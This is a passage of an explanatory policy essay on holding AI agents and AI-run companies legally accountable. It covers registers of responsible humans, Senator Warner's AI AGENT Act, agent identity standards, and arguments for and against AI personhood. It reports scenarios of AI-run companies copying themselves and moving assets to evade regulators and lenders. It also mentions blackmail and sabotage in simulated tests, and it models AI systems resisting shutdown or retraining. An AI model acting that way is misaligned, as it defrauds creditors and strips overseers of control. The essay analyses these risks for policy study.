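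In the main scenario of *AI-run companies could copy themselves to dodge the law* (Markovic, 2026), thousands of M-corps register in the Marshall Islands and do business in the United States or the European Union. When a regulator acts against one of them, the group files many court challenges at once, moves any assets the regulator could reach to sister companies, and creates new companies to hold them. The lender in the example would have to pursue its $50,000 through one company after another.

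Moving assets is the most believable part, since people already do this with shell companies and AI would make it cheaper. The court challenges would be harder to organise. Companies need a lawyer in US federal courts, so the group would have to find many lawyers willing to risk their licences. US banks also have to identify a human before opening an account, though the group could avoid banks by keeping its money in cryptocurrency.

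Hoel and Aguirre also argue that an M-corp would have less reason to obey the law. If breaking a rule would earn $1 million and the expected fine is $600,000, an M-corp that seeks only profit would break it, while a human manager would also have to consider the chance of prison. A prosecutor who has to prove what the company intended might face millions or even billions of documents recording the AI's reasoning. Delaware's draft would make intent easier to prove in civil disputes by presuming that the AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts.

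*AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), by Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon, treats a state's power to dissolve a company as an off-switch that already exists. Dissolution stops the company from trading or owning property in its own name, but the AI software keeps running and can operate through another company. A US regulator also can't dissolve companies registered in the Marshall Islands, so the government there would have to do it.

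Hoel's *Here on the threshold of an AI “rights monster”* (2026) raises the further concern that an AI running a company "inherits" the company's rights, including the right to spend money to influence elections. The rights still belong to the company, and its owners can forbid the spending, but this matters very little if they never check what the AI does.

Hoel and Aguirre would let a company register or do business in a jurisdiction only if an identifiable human really controls it and answers for its actions. They would create a national register of AI agents, with identifiers like licence plates that link each agent to a human supervisor. They would ban AI reasoning that people can't read, and make developers of opaque agents bear more of the liability. Stricter international rules against money laundering could keep M-corps from using banks.

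With such a register, the lender could look up both copies and might find that they have the same supervisor, which would be good evidence that the two companies were acting together. The supervisor might not have to repay the loan, because a person who runs a company doesn't normally owe its debts. But a supervisor who could go to prison for fraud has a strong reason to stop the transfer.

### People who lend their names

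Hoel and Aguirre admit they don't know how to stop people from taking money to act as the accountable human. They also haven't worked out how far one country could restrict companies formed in another.

Paid stand-ins could defeat a requirement to name a responsible human. A criminal group might pay someone with no savings $500 to put their name on a company they know nothing about. The register would look complete, but a lender trying to recover a loan to the company would find a person who can't repay it or explain where the money went.

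A precise test of control would help courts and officials recognise such arrangements. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) asks whether someone can notice a serious problem, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what it did, and whether they have something to lose by failing to act. McKee wrote the test for AI laboratories, but it also works for small companies. Someone without a password to the company's accounts can't stop a payment, so they would fail. McKee also wants the power to halt the system to have been used or tested, which is a stricter requirement than the sworn statement in Delaware's draft.

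Even an honest supervisor may have less control than it seems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. This figure would be more informative if compared with the share who would have chosen the same option without the agent's influence. The paper suggests mixing deliberately flawed proposals in with the real ones and counting how many the human rejects. An official could use the same test on a supervisor who claims to review everything.

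Another solution is to make the human pay. According to *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026), Argentina's bill for "non-human corporations" would still require a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability. This is stricter than Delaware's draft, which normally protects the owner from liability. If the promoter's liability covers ordinary debts, the lender could claim the $50,000 from the promoter regardless of which copy has it.

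Under unlimited liability, creditors can recover only what the promoter owns, so a group could still hire someone with no assets as its promoter. A government could also require a deposit or insurance. It could search the register for people listed as controlling 3,000 companies, since nobody could supervise that many.

### Authority that the user can withdraw

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act covers an earlier stage, when a user first gives an agent access to an account. The bill's full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI reported its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack. The Office of Senator Mark Warner (2026) presented the bill as a way to promote competition as well as safety and trust.

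The competition part of the June draft would require online platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers to provide an interface for AI agents that users choose themselves, according to an analysis by Tech Policy Press. This could stop a large shop from blocking every agent except its own.

In return, the agents would have to meet certain standards. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Discussion Draft* (2026) calls them "custodial user agents". The user would have to expressly authorise such an agent to deal with a platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". A general permission to "handle my shopping" might not be limited enough to qualify.

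A summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner lists what the agent would owe its user:

- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.
- It must act with the care and skill of an ordinarily prudent person in a similar position.
- It must keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user, unless the user has told it to delete them.
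- It may not pass its authority on without the user's express, specific and revocable consent.

Providers couldn't easily avoid these duties through their terms of service. According to Biometric Update, a court would disregard terms that conflict with the duties when deciding what a user could reasonably expect. This would help the traveller whose agent bought a $400 ticket instead of holding it, as well as a user whose agent picks a more expensive item because its provider has a deal with the seller.

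The rule on passing on authority is the most relevant to copying because it covers transfers to another company, agent or AI system. A second copy with its own access to the user's account would probably count as another agent. If the shop agent's owner never agreed to the copy, the transfer broke the rule, and the records should show when it happened.

But the duties protect users, and the lender isn't a user. The draft gives the records to the user, so the lender might need a court order to see them. A user who planned the fraud could have told the agent to delete the records. The draft also counts someone who operates their own agent as its provider, so that person would owe these duties mainly to themselves. The bill wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much either, because no consumer had sent those agents to act on their behalf.

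### What technical identifiers can prove

The draft also directs the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to identify protocols and technical standards that let agents work across platforms, according to DLA Piper (2026). These standards would make it easier for platforms to accept outside agents, but they wouldn't necessarily identify the person responsible for an agent.

Companies have already built much of the technology. The Model Context Protocol connects AI agents to tools and data, and the Agent2Agent Protocol lets agents from different companies communicate. Systems such as OAuth and SPIFFE check programs' credentials, and Microsoft's Entra Agent ID helps businesses keep track of the agents they use. In September 2026 the chip company Nvidia announced a platform that runs each agent in an isolated space and can quarantine one that tries to leave.

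Blycha and colleagues argue that these tools can prove that an agent exists and had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had the right to do so. In the example, the lender's computer might confirm that the first copy had a valid login to the shop's account, but that wouldn't show whether the shop's owner had agreed to a loan.

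To close this gap, Blycha and colleagues propose registering each AI agent as a legal object linked to one or more identified people or companies. The agent would carry machine-readable contracts and laws, which a separate system would check whenever it acted. The responsible person could withdraw the agent's authority at any time. Their definition of an AI agent includes agents created by other agents, even as copies, so the shop agent's second copy would need to be covered too. If other businesses dealt only with registered agents, the first copy could not send the money anywhere without identifying a responsible person or company.

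The framework is ambitious, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside it as one of its limits. Laws that use words like "reasonable" are also difficult to translate into rules that software can check.

*Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating* (2026) proposes a scheme that records how people can control a program. The record would show whether anyone can change the program, who holds the administrator's key and what can be recovered if the program malfunctions. A simple program that nobody can alter is predictable, so its fixed code can serve as the safeguard. A program that runs on an AI model or sets its own goals would need live human control or a working way to recover from its mistakes before it could act.

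A way to recover the money would help the lender more than a name would. If the shop agent's payments could be reversed within a day, someone might notice the $50,000 transfer and cancel it. This would inconvenience honest businesses that need to be paid immediately, so it makes most sense for large transfers to new recipients.

### Whether rights for AI would make people safer

Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, two of the people behind the A-corp, had already made a bolder proposal in 2024. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) explains that they argued for giving AI systems economic rights like those of companies, so that an AI system could own property, make contracts and sue. Their reason was human safety, so the argument doesn't depend on whether AI can suffer.

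The argument starts from the premise that some powerful AI systems will have goals that people don't share, because nobody knows how to give a system exactly the intended goals. Blackmail and sabotage in simulated tests offer some support for this premise, though they don't show how often a real system would behave this way. Critics can accept the premise and conclude the opposite, that people should not build such systems or should control them more tightly.

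The next premise is that if AI systems have no rights, they and people each have a reason to strike first. People can switch an AI system off or retrain it whenever they like, so a system that wants to keep its goals has little to lose by resisting. People who expect resistance have a reason to shut it down early. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both attack, while if only one attacks, the attacker gets 5 and the victim 0. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

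Salib and Goldstein then argue that trade would change the incentives. If an AI system can be paid for its work and keep the money, both sides make small, steady gains while they remain at peace. Suppose these gains are worth 4 to each. Holding back is now worth 7 if the other side does the same, compared with 5 for attacking. A right not to be mistreated would achieve much less on its own, because it gives neither side much to lose. This resembles the theory that countries that trade with each other are less likely to go to war.

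The argument has two weaknesses. First, a side that expects to be attacked still does better by attacking, since it gets 1 instead of 0, so trade helps only if both sides trust that peace will last. Second, if a system became capable enough to take everything and manage without people, its gain from attacking might rise from 5 to 10, and trade would no longer be enough to keep the peace. The argument therefore works best for systems that are powerful enough to be dangerous but still need human customers and suppliers.

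The final premise is that courts can penalize an AI system that owns property, because it has something to lose in a lawsuit, such as $50,000, whereas a system with nothing can't be fined. The copying example raises a serious problem for this premise. If the first copy gives its money to the second, the lender is left suing a copy with no money, and a court can't easily tell whether the two are one debtor or two. Rights would work as a safety measure only after someone had found a way to count AI systems, which the A-corp was designed to provide.

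Hoel objects that rights by their nature mean freedom from control, and that AI systems would use any rights they gained to push for more. Because AI systems can be copied, a right to vote would soon let them outvote humans. Salib and Goldstein's proposal doesn't include voting, so this objection depends on other rights leading to the right to vote.

A more practical worry is that giving AI systems rights could make it unlawful to switch off a dangerous one. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman have raised it. Alexander and Simon reply that US law already balances rights against each other. Even if some future AI had a right to continued existence, they think that in almost every case that matters for safety, the law would allow a reversible suspension that saves the system's state. Permanent deletion would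 be harder to justify. Their answer is convincing about the law, but suspension works only if someone can reach every copy of the system.

Other critics think new rights are unnecessary or harmful. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) notes that software already makes contracts for people without being a legal person, and warns that a legal shield for AI would add to the problems limited liability causes. Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, calls the idea of robot rights a smokescreen that could help companies escape accountability.

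For the agents that shop and trade today, the critics have the better case. A company with human owners can already hold money that a court might seize, and it also gives the lender a person to pursue. Salib and Goldstein's argument is about more powerful systems that people can no longer reliably switch off, and it deserves more attention if such systems appear.

### Bans on AI personhood

At least four US states explicitly prohibit AI personhood, according to Hoel and Aguirre. *Should AIs be people too?* (Brakel, 2026) reports that supporters of personhood include the Sentience Institute and the AI Rights Institute. Brakel wrote it for the Future of Life Institute, which opposes AI personhood.

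A ban like the one Ohio has been considering makes it clear that an AI system can't own the $50,000 or be the only party responsible for the loan. California's AB 316 does something similar for claims of harm, since a defendant can't blame the AI for acting on its own. But Ohio's kind of ban doesn't stop anyone from letting software run an ordinary company. Both of the shop agent's LLCs would remain lawful under it, and the lender would still have to find the second one.
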